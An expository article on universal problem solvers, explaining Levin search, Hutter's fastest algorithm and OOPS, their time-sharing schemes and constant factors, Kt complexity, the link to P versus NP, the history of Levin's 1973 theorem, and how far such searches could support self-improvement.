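# Universal search and asymptotically optimal problem solvers as routes to self-improvement

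## What is a universal problem solver, and why might it lead to self-improvement?

A universal problem solver is an algorithm that solves any problem from a very broad class almost as fast as the best program for that problem. Its designer doesn't need to know which program that is. The algorithm runs every possible program, or searches for proofs about every possible program, and divides its time to limit how much useless programs delay a good one. "Almost as fast" means "as fast, up to constants" that do not grow with the problem but can be astronomically large. The three classic designs are Levin search, by the mathematician Leonid Levin; Hutter's algorithm, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter; and the Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber.

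A search through all programs could lead to self-improvement because a program that finds better programs is itself a program, so the search will eventually reach it. The difficulty is how long this takes.

### Programs, codes and shares of time

A computer program in any language can be represented as a string of bits. A universal computer is a machine that can run any program it is given as input. The usual mathematical model is the universal Turing machine, and an ordinary laptop is also a universal computer, except that its memory is finite. Since programs are finite strings of 0s and 1s, a simple routine can list them all, starting with the strings of one bit, then those of two bits, and so on. Most of the strings are gibberish, and some are programs that loop forever. But the list also includes the best factoring program anyone has written, as well as factoring programs that nobody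 has thought of.

A search that runs all programs side by side has to give each one a share of its time. An obvious rule is to give program p the share 2^(-l(p)), where l(p) is its length in bits, so that a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time and a 20-bit program about a millionth. But if every bit string counts as a program, these shares add up to more than the total time. There are 2^n strings of n bits, and each gets the share 2^(-n), so the strings of any one length already use up all the time.

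The fix is to allow only programs from a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another. The strings 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a code. A set containing both 10 and 101 does not, because 101 begins with 10. Writing every bit twice and adding 01 at the end turns any set of strings into a prefix-free code, but makes the strings longer. For example, 101 becomes 11001101.

In a prefix-free code, the shares sum to at most 1. To see why, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The record begins with program p with probability 2^(-l(p)), because each of the first l(p) tosses has to match. No record can begin with two different programs, since one would then be a prefix of the other. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities sum to at most 1. This bound is called the Kraft inequality. For the four strings above,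 the sum is exactly 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, uses the inequality to ensure that his algorithm never allocates more time than is available.

A program p that gets a 2^(-l(p)) share of the computing time runs 2^(l(p)) times slower than it would alone. This factor depends on the program but not on the size of the problem, and Levin search relies on this.

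### Problems with and without a verifier

If a machine runs every program, nearly all the outputs will be wrong, so it needs a way to pick out the right one. This is easy for the search problems Levin defined in *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. They have the form "given x, find some y of comparable length such that A(x, y) holds", where an algorithm can check the property A in time comparable to the length of x. Two quantities are comparable here if each grows no faster than a fixed power of the other. The program that checks A is called the verifier.

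Factoring is the standard example of a problem whose answers are easier to check than to find. Finding a factor of 8,051 by hand takes some work, but checking that 83 is a factor takes a single division, since 8,051 = 83 × 97. It makes no difference which program proposed 83, or whether anyone understands how it works. A wrong proposal wastes only the time of one check.

Many mathematical problems have this form. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory of algorithmic probability, used the term "machine inversion" for finding an x such that M(x) = c, given a known program M and a desired output c. Solomonoff (2013), *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, which was written in the mid-1980s but is dated here by its online copy, lists solving equations such as x + sin x = 3, proving theorems (where M checks proofs) and symbolic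 integration (where M differentiates the proposed answer). He also included time-limited optimization problems, such as finding, before a deadline, the cheapest design that meets a specification. In these problems, M scores each candidate and the search keeps the best one found.

Multiplying two matrices, square tables of numbers, is different. The specification fixes the right answer for every input, which makes the problem well-defined, but a quick test of a proposed answer may not exist. The schoolbook method needs n²(2n − 1) arithmetic operations for two tables with n rows each, or roughly 2n³, and cleverer methods need on the order of n^2.81. Hutter pointed out that, to his knowledge, verifying a product also costs at least on the order of n^2.81. A search that verifies every output therefore has no hope of exploiting a much faster multiplication program, even if one exists and the search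 is already running it. (A randomized check is quicker, but with a small probability it passes a wrong product.)

Because the unknown program itself must be trustworthy here, Hutter's algorithm requires a proof that the program computes the specified function on every input. This widens the range from search problems to all well-defined problems, but Hutter says his theorem does not help when the problem is poorly specified.

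### Running time and the constants that O-notation hides

Computer scientists express running time as a function of input size n, where n might be the number of digits in the number to factor or the number of rows in a matrix. O-notation describes only how fast that function grows. A running time t(n) is O(g(n)) if there are fixed numbers c and m such that t(n) ≤ c · g(n) for every n ≥ m. By this standard, 1000n steps and n + 1,000,000 steps are both O(n), and both are better than n² steps, even though n² is the smallest of the three for every n below 1000.

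| n | n² | 1000n | n + 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,010 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,010,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

A program that takes n² steps is faster than one that takes 1000n steps until n reaches 1,000. Someone whose inputs never exceed 500 is better off using the n² program, even though it is asymptotically slower.

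The two linear programs also have different kinds of constant. The 1000 in 1000n is multiplicative, so it makes the running time 1000 times longer however large the input. The million in n + 1,000,000 is additive, so its relative effect shrinks as the input grows. It doubles the running time at n = 1,000,000 but adds only 0.1% at n = 1,000,000,000. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, therefore calls additive constants generally preferable, but warns that constants of either kind may make universal search infeasible in practice.

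An algorithm is asymptotically optimal if it is as fast as the best algorithm on large inputs, apart from constants that do not depend on the input. Universal solvers have this kind of guarantee, but the constants it ignores are unusually large in their case. The search gives a 100-bit program, about as long as 13 characters of ordinary text, a 2^(-100) share of the time, so the program runs about 10^30 times slower than it would alone. O-notation leaves out this slowdown because it is a constant factor. Hutter says the notation can be "severely misleading" for this reason, since even 10^42 counts as O(1), the symbol for a quantity that stays below a fixed bound.

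### Bias

Dividing search time among programs amounts to betting on which ones will lead to the solution. A bias P is a probability distribution over programs that sets each program's share of the time. The simplest case, P(p) = 2^(-l(p)), favors short programs. Every search over infinitely many programs has some bias, because the shares sum to at most 1 and so cannot all be equal and positive. Even a search that tries candidates in a fixed order, without using probabilities, favors earlier candidates over later ones.

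A case with two candidates shows how a bias affects running time. A planning program can use depth-first search, which follows one line of moves to its end before starting another, or breadth-first search, which advances all lines together and may run out of fast memory. Moving the data to disk can then slow it down by a factor of 10,000 or more. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, suggests running both with half the time each, which takes at most twice as long as running the better one alone. A designer who expects depth-first search to win could give it 90 percent of the time. That reduces the slowdown to a factor of about 1.1 if the guess is right, but raises it to 10 if the guess is wrong.

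The choice of what to try first should depend on how long each attempt takes as well as how likely it is to succeed. Solomonoff illustrated this with a gambling house where every bet carries the same prize, bet i wins with probability p_i, and placing it costs d_i dollars. The gambler who always takes the remaining bet with the largest p_i/d_i spends the least money, on average, before winning. The same rule applies to ordering a search, with time in place of money. Suppose one method works with probability 1/2 and takes 100 minutes, while another works with probability 1/10 and takes 2 minutes. Trying the 2-minute method first gives an expected time of 2 + 0.9 × 100 = 92 minutes, compared with 100 + 0.5 × 2 = 101 minutes for the reverse order.

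In practice nobody knows these times in advance, but Solomonoff proved that a version of Levin's method comes within a factor of 2 of the fastest possible search, provided that the probability distribution contains all the information anyone has about solving the problem. He immediately warned that a superficial reader might mistake this for a solution to most of artificial intelligence. I think it isn't one because somebody still has to put the knowledge into the distribution.

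### Three things called self-improvement

"Self-improvement" can mean at least three things, and universal search bears on each differently.

The most modest form of self-improvement is finding a faster program for a task. A system that multiplies matrices by the schoolbook method, discovers an n^2.81 method and switches to it has improved at multiplying matrices. It still discovers methods the same way, and it starts the next task from scratch.

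A system can also learn a better bias from the tasks it has solved. If the solutions to earlier problems keep using the same subroutine, the system can raise the probability of programs that contain it. Raising a program's probability from 2^(-40) to 2^(-20) cuts the time needed to find it by a factor of about a million. However, the rule for adjusting probabilities may remain as a human programmer wrote it.

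Self-improvement in its most ambitious sense means rewriting the search procedure, the code that determines which programs to try, how long to run them and what to learn from the results.

Levin search is meant only to solve the current task about as fast as the best program for it would, and it carries nothing over to the next task. Hutter's algorithm also looks for a faster program, but accepts only programs with proofs of correctness and speed. OOPS is meant to improve its bias by storing successful programs for later ones to use. It can also partly rewrite its search, because a program being tested can change the probabilities of its own possible continuations.

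Schmidhuber defends this last step by arguing that programs that solve problems are not fundamentally different from programs that alter the search for solutions. Both are bit strings, so one search can cover both. This shows that better search procedures lie within the search space, but not that they are short enough, or probable enough under the current bias, to be found in a reasonable time.

Asymptotic theory cannot settle that question, because Levin search already has the best possible order of growth on search problems. Learning from experience can therefore improve only the constants, which, as Schmidhuber remarks, is no gain from an asymptotic point of view. On a finite computer, however, nearly all the useful improvement would have to come from reducing those constants.

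### Chronology

The journal *Problemy Peredachi Informatsii* received Levin's two-page paper on 7 June 1972 and published it in 1973. In a 2021 talk, *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his mentor Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea of an optimal search too abstract, and that he published in a hurry because he was in trouble with the communist authorities. According to *On Kolmogorov Machines and Related Issues*, the theorem on optimal search remained virtually unknown, partly because it appeared without a proof. Solomonoff took up the method in the 1980s and recast problem-solving knowledge as a probability distribution. He presented much of his work at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in August 1984. In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues published adaptive Levin search, which raises a program's probability each time that program solves a problem.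 Hutter's algorithm appeared in a journal in June 2002, and Schmidhuber issued the first report on OOPS the following month.

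## How does Levin search work, and what does it guarantee?

Levin search takes a problem x and a verifier, runs every program on x, giving each a fixed share of the time, and stops at the first output that the verifier accepts. If some program p solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check its answer, Levin search solves it in at most 2^(l(p)) · t steps.

Levin search has two versions, one that runs all programs in parallel and one that runs them one at a time under a time limit that keeps doubling.

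### Running all programs side by side

In the side-by-side version, program p gets a 2^(-l(p)) share of the computing steps. There are infinitely many programs, but at any moment the machine has started only finitely many of them. A 20-bit program gets about one step in a million, so the search can run for about a million steps before starting it.

When a program halts, the verifier checks its output. The time this takes counts against that program's share of the running time, so a program that prints gibberish can't slow down the others.

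After N steps in total, program p has received 2^(-l(p)) · N of them. If p needs t steps to produce its answer and have it checked, it finishes once N reaches 2^(l(p)) · t, ignoring the cost of switching between programs. The search ends sooner if another program solves the problem first. The search time is therefore at most the smallest value of 2^(l(p)) · t among all programs that solve the problem.

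Suppose two programs solve a problem. One is 20 bits long and needs 1,000 steps, while the other is 60 bits long and needs only 100. On a machine that performs 10^9 steps a second, the bounds are:

| Program length | Steps when run alone | Bound on search steps | Time at 10^9 steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1,000 | about 10^9 | about 1 second |
| 60 bits | 100 | about 10^20 | about 3,650 years |

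The longer program is ten times faster, but the search would take about 10^11 times longer to reach its answer than the short program's. The longer program would have to be 2^40 (about a trillion) times faster than the short one to make up for its 40 extra bits. Levin search will therefore return the short program's answer unless it reaches a third program's answer first.

### Restarting with a doubling time limit

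Running programs side by side requires keeping each one's unfinished state in memory. The second version avoids this by working in phases and restarting programs from scratch in each one. It starts with a time limit T = 1 and runs each program q in turn for at most P(q)T steps, where P(q) is the program's probability under the bias. If nothing passes the verifier, it doubles T and begins the next phase. Each phase takes at most T steps, because the probabilities sum to at most 1, and runs finitely many programs, because a program allotted less than one step can't run.

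The prefix-free code from the previous section has programs 0, 10, 110 and 111. Suppose that only 110 solves the problem, in 5 steps including the check. Its probability is 1/8, so it gets 4 steps in the phase with T = 32, which is too few, and 8 steps in the phase with T = 64, which is enough. All the phases together take at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64 = 127 steps. Running the programs side by side would take at most 8 × 5 = 40 steps.

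In general, p succeeds in the first phase where P(p)T is at least t. The previous phase was too short, so T is less than 2t/P(p). The phases up to and including this one take less than 2T in total, which is less than 4t/P(p). Restarting therefore multiplies the side-by-side bound by at most 4. One factor of 2 comes from overshooting the necessary limit, and the other from repeating earlier work. Schmidhuber points out that roughly half the total time still goes to the last value of T.

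He uses this to define a standard for search methods that accounts for constants. A search is n-bias-optimal if, within any total time T_max, it solves every problem that has a solution p needing at most P(p)T_max/n steps. By the calculation above, the doubling version is 4-bias-optimal.

Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* misprints the bound on Levin search as O(P(p)f(k)) steps, where f(k) is the number of steps program p needs on a problem of size k. The probability P(p) should be in the denominator, as in his *The New AI*, which gives O(f(k)/P(p)). Taken literally, the misprinted formula would make a search for a program with probability 2^(-20) about a million times faster than the program itself.

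The proof works for any bias P(p), including one learned from data, not just 2^(-l(p)). *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) extends Levin's guarantees to language models, though with different proof techniques.

### The SIMPLE schedule

The computer scientists Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proposed an even simpler schedule, called SIMPLE, which ignores program length and uses only a program's position in a list. Program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, program 3 on every second step still left after that, and so on. The sequence of programs begins 1213121412131215.

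Program k first runs at step 2^(k-1) and then once every 2^k steps, so its t-th step comes at step 2^(k-1) + (t − 1) · 2^k of the whole search. This is within the bound Hutter quotes, 2^k · t + 2^(k-1), where t again includes the check.

The factor 2^k can be far larger than 2^(l(p)). There may be hundreds of thousands of programs of 20 bits or fewer. If the program we want is a 20-bit one at number 500,000 on the list, SIMPLE slows it down by a factor of 2^500,000, compared with 2^20 for a search that allocates time by program length.

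Li and Vitányi suggested that SIMPLE therefore scales worse as k grows than SEARCH, their version with phases, but Hutter showed that it doesn't. SEARCH is itself a program, so it has a fixed position on SIMPLE's list. SIMPLE runs it along with every other program, and is slower than SEARCH by at most a factor of 2 raised to that position. This factor doesn't depend on the problem or on k, but it is large, and Hutter recommends SEARCH in practice. His argument applies to any search procedure on the list.

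### Kt and the difficulty of a single problem

Computer scientists usually measure the difficulty of a whole family of problems, such as factoring n-digit numbers, by how running time grows with n. Levin search also gives a measure of difficulty for a single problem.

The measure is a version of Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, partly because a short program may run for any length of time before it halts. Levin's remedy was to charge for time as well. For a problem x and a solution w, Levin defines Kt(w|x) as the smallest value of

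l(p) + log₂ t

over all programs p that produce w from x, where t is the running time including the check that w is correct. In the example above, the 20-bit program scores 20 + log₂ 1,000, or about 30, and the 60-bit program scores about 66.6. If these were the only programs that produced the solution, its Kt would be about 30.

Levin search finds solutions in order of Kt, apart from rounding. In the phase with T = 2^k, each program p gets 2^(k − l(p)) steps, so a program that needs t steps finishes if l(p) + log₂ t is at most k. The phase therefore produces every solution with Kt up to k. All phases up to and including this one take fewer than 2^(k+1) steps in total, so the difficulty of a problem, in bits, is the Kt of its easiest solution.

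This order differs from that of an ordinary brute-force search, which tries candidate solutions by length. A short proof may take longer to find than a long one. Levin gives the example of asking how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's theorem in particular, rather than of theorems in general.

It also follows from Kt that the search need not discover a general method. To factor 8,051, a program could just print a stored answer, 83, which is 1010011 in binary. That takes seven bits plus whatever the language needs for a print instruction, and is probably shorter than any real factoring program. For a number whose smallest factor has 300 digits, the printing program would need about 1,000 bits, and the search would be much more likely to find a general factoring program first. But the verifier checks only the answer, so a program that passes may fail on the next number. A system that saves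 successful programs for reuse has to test separately whether they work on other problems.

The program Levin search finds may also be a poor one to keep because it is slow. In *Frontier Search*, Sun, Glasmachers and colleagues point out that someone who plans to run a program many times may prefer a longer but faster program than the one Levin search would choose. Their method lets the user choose a cost function of length and time, and always advances the program whose next step has the lowest value under that function.

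Some cost functions lose the linear bound. If the cost is the program's position i in the list multiplied by its running time t, the guarantee becomes i · t · log(i · t). The weights 1/i add up to infinity, so they can't serve as fixed shares of the time, whereas the weights 2^(-l(p)) can because their sum is finite. If the cost is t(i + t), which strongly favors fast programs, the search takes at least on the order of t² steps.

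### How the theorem came to be published

The search method grew out of Soviet work on *perebor* (Russian for brute-force search). In the 1950s the mathematician Sergey Yablonsky claimed to have proved that one problem about Boolean functions, which take and return only true or false, could not be solved without it. According to Levin, Kolmogorov thought the claim baseless because the proof covered only one type of algorithm. At a seminar, Kolmogorov also challenged mathematicians over the common belief that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes on the order of n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba soon found a faster method, which showed that intuition about what is hard can be wrong.

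Levin was excited by Kolmogorov's use of a universal machine to define the complexity of a string. He noticed that a similar construction gave an optimal algorithm for what is now called Tiling, the problem of filling a grid under rules about which tiles may be neighbors. Every other search problem can be translated into Tiling, so he had an optimal algorithm for all of them.

Kolmogorov found optimality too abstract. He was much more interested in the translation and told Levin to publish that instead. Levin now has some sympathy with him, since proving specific lower bounds looked less hopeless then than it does today. But at the time Levin did not want to publish until he had translated search problems into ones that mathematicians already cared about, and he spent years trying to do so with graph isomorphism and small circuits.

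The threat of losing access to journals ended the delay. Levin submitted several papers in 1972, and Kolmogorov agreed to let him include the optimal search in one of them.

By then Levin's results had already excited specialists. Trakhtenbrot (1984), in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, says that Levin lectured on them in Moscow and Leningrad in 1971. When Levin came to Novosibirsk in April 1972, a colleague visiting from Riga telephoned Trakhtenbrot to say that the results were a turning point.

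The paper's first theorem drew most of the excitement. It lists six problems, including a form of Tiling, and states that if any search problem is hard, all six are. Stephen Cook had independently made much the same discovery in North America, and such problems are now called NP-complete. In the second theorem, Levin states that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and an added term comparable, in his sense, to the length of x, which leaves room for the time spent checking.

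The paper doesn't prove the second theorem and, as Lipton noted in *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011), it doesn't describe the optimal algorithm either. Trakhtenbrot believes this contributed to the theorem's neglect. His group in Novosibirsk never learned what Levin's algorithm was, so Vladimir Sazonov worked out his own and published it in 1980. Even in 2003, Schmidhuber wrote only that the doubling method "may be the algorithm Levin was referring to".

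The missing proof is easier to supply today. *The Levin Translation* (2024), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes using the language model Claude to translate Levin's paper and then fill in the proofs. Claude's suggested proof of the second theorem simulates all possible algorithms in parallel. Its output included a warning that the proofs were educated guesses and might differ from Levin's.

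### What the guarantee says about factoring and satisfiability

Factoring fits the theorem well because proposed factors can be checked quickly. *the best algorithm ever* (2023) describes a verifier that multiplies the proposed prime factors together, compares the product with the original number, and uses a fast test to confirm that each factor is prime. Nobody knows whether any ordinary computer program can find the factors in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the number of digits. If such a program exists, Levin search already factors in polynomial time.

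Levin search can benefit from a program that nobody can prove correct or fast, because the verifier checks each answer as it arrives. *Universal Search* (2003), an earlier post on the same blog, notes that there may be a good factoring heuristic of this kind. Hutter's algorithm would not benefit from such a heuristic because it relies on proofs.

The satisfiability problem, or SAT, connects Levin search to P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science. A SAT formula combines variables that can each be true or false, as in "(a or b) and (not a or c)". The task is to choose values that make the formula true, such as a = true and c = true. Checking one assignment of values is quick, but a formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments.

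P is the class of yes-or-no questions that some program can answer in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. SAT, the question of whether a given formula is satisfiable, is in NP because a satisfying assignment serves as the certificate. SAT is also NP-complete, so P = NP if and only if some polynomial-time program answers it correctly for every formula.

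Levin search needs a program that finds a satisfying assignment, but one can be built from a program that only decides whether a formula is satisfiable. The new program first runs the decision program on the original formula. If the formula is satisfiable, it sets the first variable to true and runs the decision program again. It keeps that value if the formula is still satisfiable and otherwise switches it to false, then does the same for each remaining variable. With n variables this takes n + 1 runs, so if the decision program takes polynomial time, finding the assignment does too.

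Suppose that P = NP. Then some program p, with a fixed length of l(p) bits, finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time. Levin search takes at most 2^(l(p)) times as long as p and its check, and because that factor is constant, Levin search also runs in polynomial time. So if P = NP, we already have a polynomial-time algorithm for finding satisfying assignments, and it fits in a few lines. Even a proof of P = NP that gave no hint of how to solve SAT would show that this algorithm runs in polynomial time.

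Nobody can state the constant, however, because it depends on the length of a program that nobody has found. If P is not equal to NP, no such program exists, and Levin search does not run in polynomial time either. Trakhtenbrot remarks that the running time of optimal search is therefore unknown. The theorem shows that no other program can beat Levin search by more than a constant factor, but it doesn't establish how fast the best program is.

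### Problems outside the guarantee

Levin search stops only when it finds a solution, so it runs forever on a problem that has none. Given the unsatisfiable formula "a and not a", it rejects every proposed assignment and keeps searching. A program on its list may correctly print "unsatisfiable", but the verifier can only check assignments, so it cannot confirm this.

Adding an exhaustive search of all 2^n assignments would make the procedure halt, but on unsatisfiable formulas it could then take exponential time even if a much faster method existed. Asking for a proof of unsatisfiability would give the verifier something to check, but nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a reasonably short proof. If we knew the length and running time of a program that solves every satisfiable formula, we could set a deadline and conclude that no satisfying assignment exists if the search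 passed it without finding one. Without those numbers, we can't tell an unsatisfiable formula from one that needs more time.

Levin's paper used the name "quasi-search problem" for deciding whether a solution exists, and claimed an optimal algorithm only for search problems proper. Trakhtenbrot adds that the guarantee covers only inputs that have a solution. In 1984 he described an open question, raised by the computer scientist Juris Hartmanis, about whether any algorithm is optimal both for inputs that have a solution and for those that don't.

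A slow verifier also weakens the guarantee. Suppose p finds an answer in 1,000 steps but checking it takes a billion. The bound is then about 2^(l(p)) times a billion, and it would hardly fall if p found the answer in 10 steps instead. The search has to spend time checking wrong answers too, as in the earlier example of matrix multiplication.

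## How does Hutter's algorithm avoid the large multiplicative constant?

Levin search tests programs by running them, so the program it needs shares computing time with many useless ones. Hutter's algorithm instead searches for proofs that a program computes the right function within a certain time bound. It calculates each proven bound for the current input and gives most of its computing power to the program with the lowest one. The time needed to find a proof still grows exponentially with the proof's length, but it doesn't depend on the input. The proof search therefore adds a constant to the running time, whereas Levin search multiplies the running time by a constant.

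### The theorem

The algorithm starts from a specification p*, which can be a slow program for the desired function or just a formal definition of it. Theorem 1 of Hutter's paper covers every program p that meets two conditions. There must be a proof that p gives the same output as p* on every input, and a proof that p takes at most t_p(x) steps on every input x. For every such p, Hutter's algorithm computes p*(x) in time at most

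5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_(t_p)(x) + c_p

The first term is five times the program's proven time bound, which may be higher than its actual running time. If a program always finishes in n² steps but the best provable bound is n³, the first term is 5n³.

In the second term, time_(t_p)(x) is the time needed to compute t_p(x). The time bound t_p is a small program that reads the input and outputs a number of steps. For schoolbook multiplication of two tables with n rows each, Hutter uses the bound 2n³. With n = 1,000, the bound is 2 billion. Computing it takes a few multiplications of short numbers, while multiplying the tables takes about 2 billion operations. The constant d_p is huge, but it multiplies only the short time needed to compute the bound.

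The last term, c_p, accounts for the time spent searching for the proof. Both c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x. Nobody has to know p, its time bound or the proofs in advance.

The theorem holds for all suitable programs, so the lowest of their bounds applies to each input. On small inputs, the lowest bound may come from a slow program with a short proof. As inputs grow, faster programs with longer proofs give the lowest bound.

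### Three processes running together

The algorithm runs three processes, A, B and C, in parallel, and each gets a fixed share of the computing time.

| Process | Share of time | Task | Term it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Search for proofs | c_p |
| B | 10% | Compute the proven time bounds for input x | d_p · time_(t_p)(x) |
| C | 80% | Run the program with the lowest bound so far | 5 · t_p(x) |

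Process A goes through the proofs of a formal system in order of length. A formal proof is a sequence of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a simple routine can check it. If the last formula states that some program p agrees with p* on every input and never takes longer than the bound t, A adds the pair (p, t) to a list. The same program can enter the list several times, perhaps with a loose bound at first and a tighter one later.

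Process B computes the time bound t(x) on the input x for each pair (p, t) on this list. It gives each pair a 2^(-l(p)-l(t)) share of its time, and a prefix-free code for the pairs keeps the sum of the shares at or below 1. This is a Levin search through time bounds. Whenever B finishes computing a bound lower than all earlier ones, it records that bound and the program p.

Process C runs one program at a time, in periods that last 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. At the start of each period it picks the program with the lowest recorded bound and runs it from the beginning. If the program halts within the period, C prints the output and stops all three processes. It doesn't need to check the output, because A has already found a proof that the program is correct.

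Until B records its first bound, C runs p* itself, provided that p* is a program. On an easy input, C may finish p* before then, and the whole algorithm takes at most five times as long as p* would alone. The constant c_p therefore limits how long a user may wait for the algorithm to find a faster program, and on an easy input the algorithm can finish long before that limit.

C uses the time bounds to choose one proven program to run. Running all of them side by side would be simpler, but it would bring back the large factor. Every computable function has infinitely many correct programs, because any program can be padded with useless instructions, and most of them are slow. If C divided its time among them by length, a fast program p would again take 2^(l(p)) times as long as it does alone. Only process B still divides its time into such small shares, and its programs only compute the time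 bounds.

### Where the factor of 5 comes from

Let T_B be the time at which B finishes computing t_p(x). From then on, the lowest recorded bound is at most t_p(x), because it never increases.

If C's periods are still shorter than the bound at this moment, C has to continue until one is longer. As in the doubling version of Levin search, overshooting and repeating earlier work each at most double the number of steps, so C takes at most 4 · t_p(x) steps. C gets only 80% of the machine's time, so these steps take at most 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

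A bound of 1,024 steps comes close to the worst case. Under Hutter's rule, the program must halt in fewer steps than the period has, so the 1,024-step period is just too short and C must go on to the 2,048-step period. The periods from 1 to 2,048 add up to 4,095 steps. At 80% of the machine's time, they take about 5,119 time units, almost exactly 5 × 1,024.

Hutter's count somewhat overestimates the running time, because it includes the whole of the last period even though C stops as soon as the program halts. In the example, C would stop after 2,047 + 1,024 = 3,071 steps, or about 3,839 time units, which lowers the factor from 5 to 3.75.

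C may instead already be in a long period when the bound arrives. Suppose C has just started running a slow program for 65,536 steps when B computes a bound of only 1,000 steps for another program. C finishes the period before it switches, and by then it has run about 131,000 steps, roughly twice as many as when the bound arrived. Hutter shows that in cases like this the total time is at most 4 · T_B. C reaches this limit if the current period has k steps and the new program needs all 2k steps of the next one, because the periods then add up to about 4k.

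The running time is therefore at most the larger of 5 · t_p(x) and 4 · T_B, and so at most their sum. The two constants come from T_B.

### Where c_p and d_p come from

Process B can't start on t_p until A has found the proof about p and t_p. Let l(proof) be the length of the shortest such proof in bits. There are fewer than 2^(l(proof)+1) proofs of this length or less. Checking one takes O(l(proof)²) steps, because it contains at most on the order of l(proof) formulas, and comparing each of them with the axioms and the earlier formulas takes O(l(proof)) steps. Process A has a tenth of the machine, so the search takes ten times the product of these numbers. The factor of 4 in front of T_B turns the 10 into 40:

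c_p = 40 · 2^(l(proof)+1) · O(l(proof)²)

Process B then gives the pair a share of 2^(-l(p)-l(t_p)) of its own tenth of the machine. Computing the bound therefore takes 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) times longer than it would alone, and multiplying by 4 again gives

d_p = 40 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p))

Levin's exponential factor remains in both formulas, and c_p is larger than anything in Levin search. The last formula of the proof contains both p and t_p, so a fully written proof is longer than the program, usually much longer. Hutter calls his bounds for the constants "tremendous". But neither constant multiplies t_p(x), the quantity that grows fastest as the input gets larger.

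These formulas assume that the machine can switch between processes without losing time. An ordinary sequential computer could run the processes in turn and restart everything with twice the time limit in each round. According to Hutter, this makes A and B up to four times slower and doesn't affect C.

Process A does not use the input x, so someone who wants to compute the same function on many inputs can save A's state after each one and continue from there. The long wait for the proof then occurs only once. The algorithm therefore improves with experience in a limited way. It gets faster at one function as its list of proven programs grows, but A has to start again for a different specification because that needs different proofs.

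### Matching a method that nobody has found

Hutter illustrates the theorem with matrix multiplication, which Levin search handles badly because checking a product is slow. Let p* be the schoolbook method. We know a faster program that needs at most c · n^2.81 operations for some constant c, and computing this bound takes only on the order of (log n)² steps. Starting from p*, Hutter's algorithm therefore multiplies matrices in at most 5c · n^2.81 steps, plus terms that soon become negligible as n grows.

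Hutter's algorithm would be useless here if the n^2.81 program were the best possible, since we could run that program directly and save the factor of 5. But nobody knows whether some program multiplies matrices in, say, d · n² log n steps for some constant d. If one exists, and if its correctness and speed have proofs in the formal system, then Hutter's algorithm already multiplies matrices in at most 5d · n² log n steps, plus lower-order terms, even though nobody has found the program or written down the proofs. Similarly, as the previous section explained, Levin search already solves satisfiability in polynomial time if any program does.

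Hutter considers the requirement of a proof a mild restriction for well-specified problems, such as solving a combinatorial puzzle or computing the digits of π. People usually prove that their algorithms are correct, and can often prove good time bounds too. The same goes for numerical methods that guarantee a certain precision within a known time. The restriction also gets around Manuel Blum's theorem, discussed in the next section, that some problems have no fastest program.

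### Programs without a quickly computable time bound

We can prove some programs correct but can't say in advance how long they will take. Hutter's examples are many numerical programs and programs for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

Every program has at least one time bound, its own running time. We can compute it by running the program and counting the steps, and this takes about as long as running the program. The term time_(t_p)(x) in the theorem is then no longer small. It can be as large as time_p(x), the running time of p itself, and the guarantee becomes

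(5 + d_p) · time_p(x) + c_p

The algorithm is still optimal up to constants, and this version of the result needs no assumption about time bounds. But d_p now multiplies the running time, so there is again a large multiplicative constant, even larger than Levin search's. The program that counts p's steps has to contain a copy of p, so l(t_p) is at least about l(p), and d_p is at least about 40 · 2^(2·l(p)). Levin search would be slower than p by a factor of only 2^(l(p)).

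The reason is that process B can find out how long p takes only by running p to the end, which was meant to be process C's job, and B has only a tiny share of the computation time. Hutter's method avoids Levin's factor only when predicting a program's running time takes much less computation than running the program.

### The fastest program is also among the shortest

Hutter's second theorem shows that, among provably correct programs, extra length gives at most a constant-factor speed advantage on large inputs. This is surprising because programmers often make programs faster by adding special cases, tables and subroutines.

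The shortest program that provably computes the same function as p*, called p', may be extremely slow. Using p' as the specification for Hutter's algorithm gives a single program that consists of p' and the code for processes A, B and C. That code has the same length for every function, so the combined program is only a constant number of bits longer than p'. By Theorem 1, it is also as fast as any provably correct program with a provable time bound, apart from the factor of 5 and the lower-order terms.

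A longer program can therefore beat this short one by a constant factor or a fixed number of steps, but its running time can't have a lower order of growth. A clever million-bit subroutine would bring no asymptotic gain, because the short program would eventually find it through process A. The short program can still be slow in practice, since its running time includes the search for that subroutine.

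The combined program is correct, but it isn't provably equivalent to p* in the formal system that A searches. In the first version of the paper, *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* (2000), Hutter claimed that it was. In the 2002 version he dropped the word "provably" and credited the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas with pointing out the subtlety.

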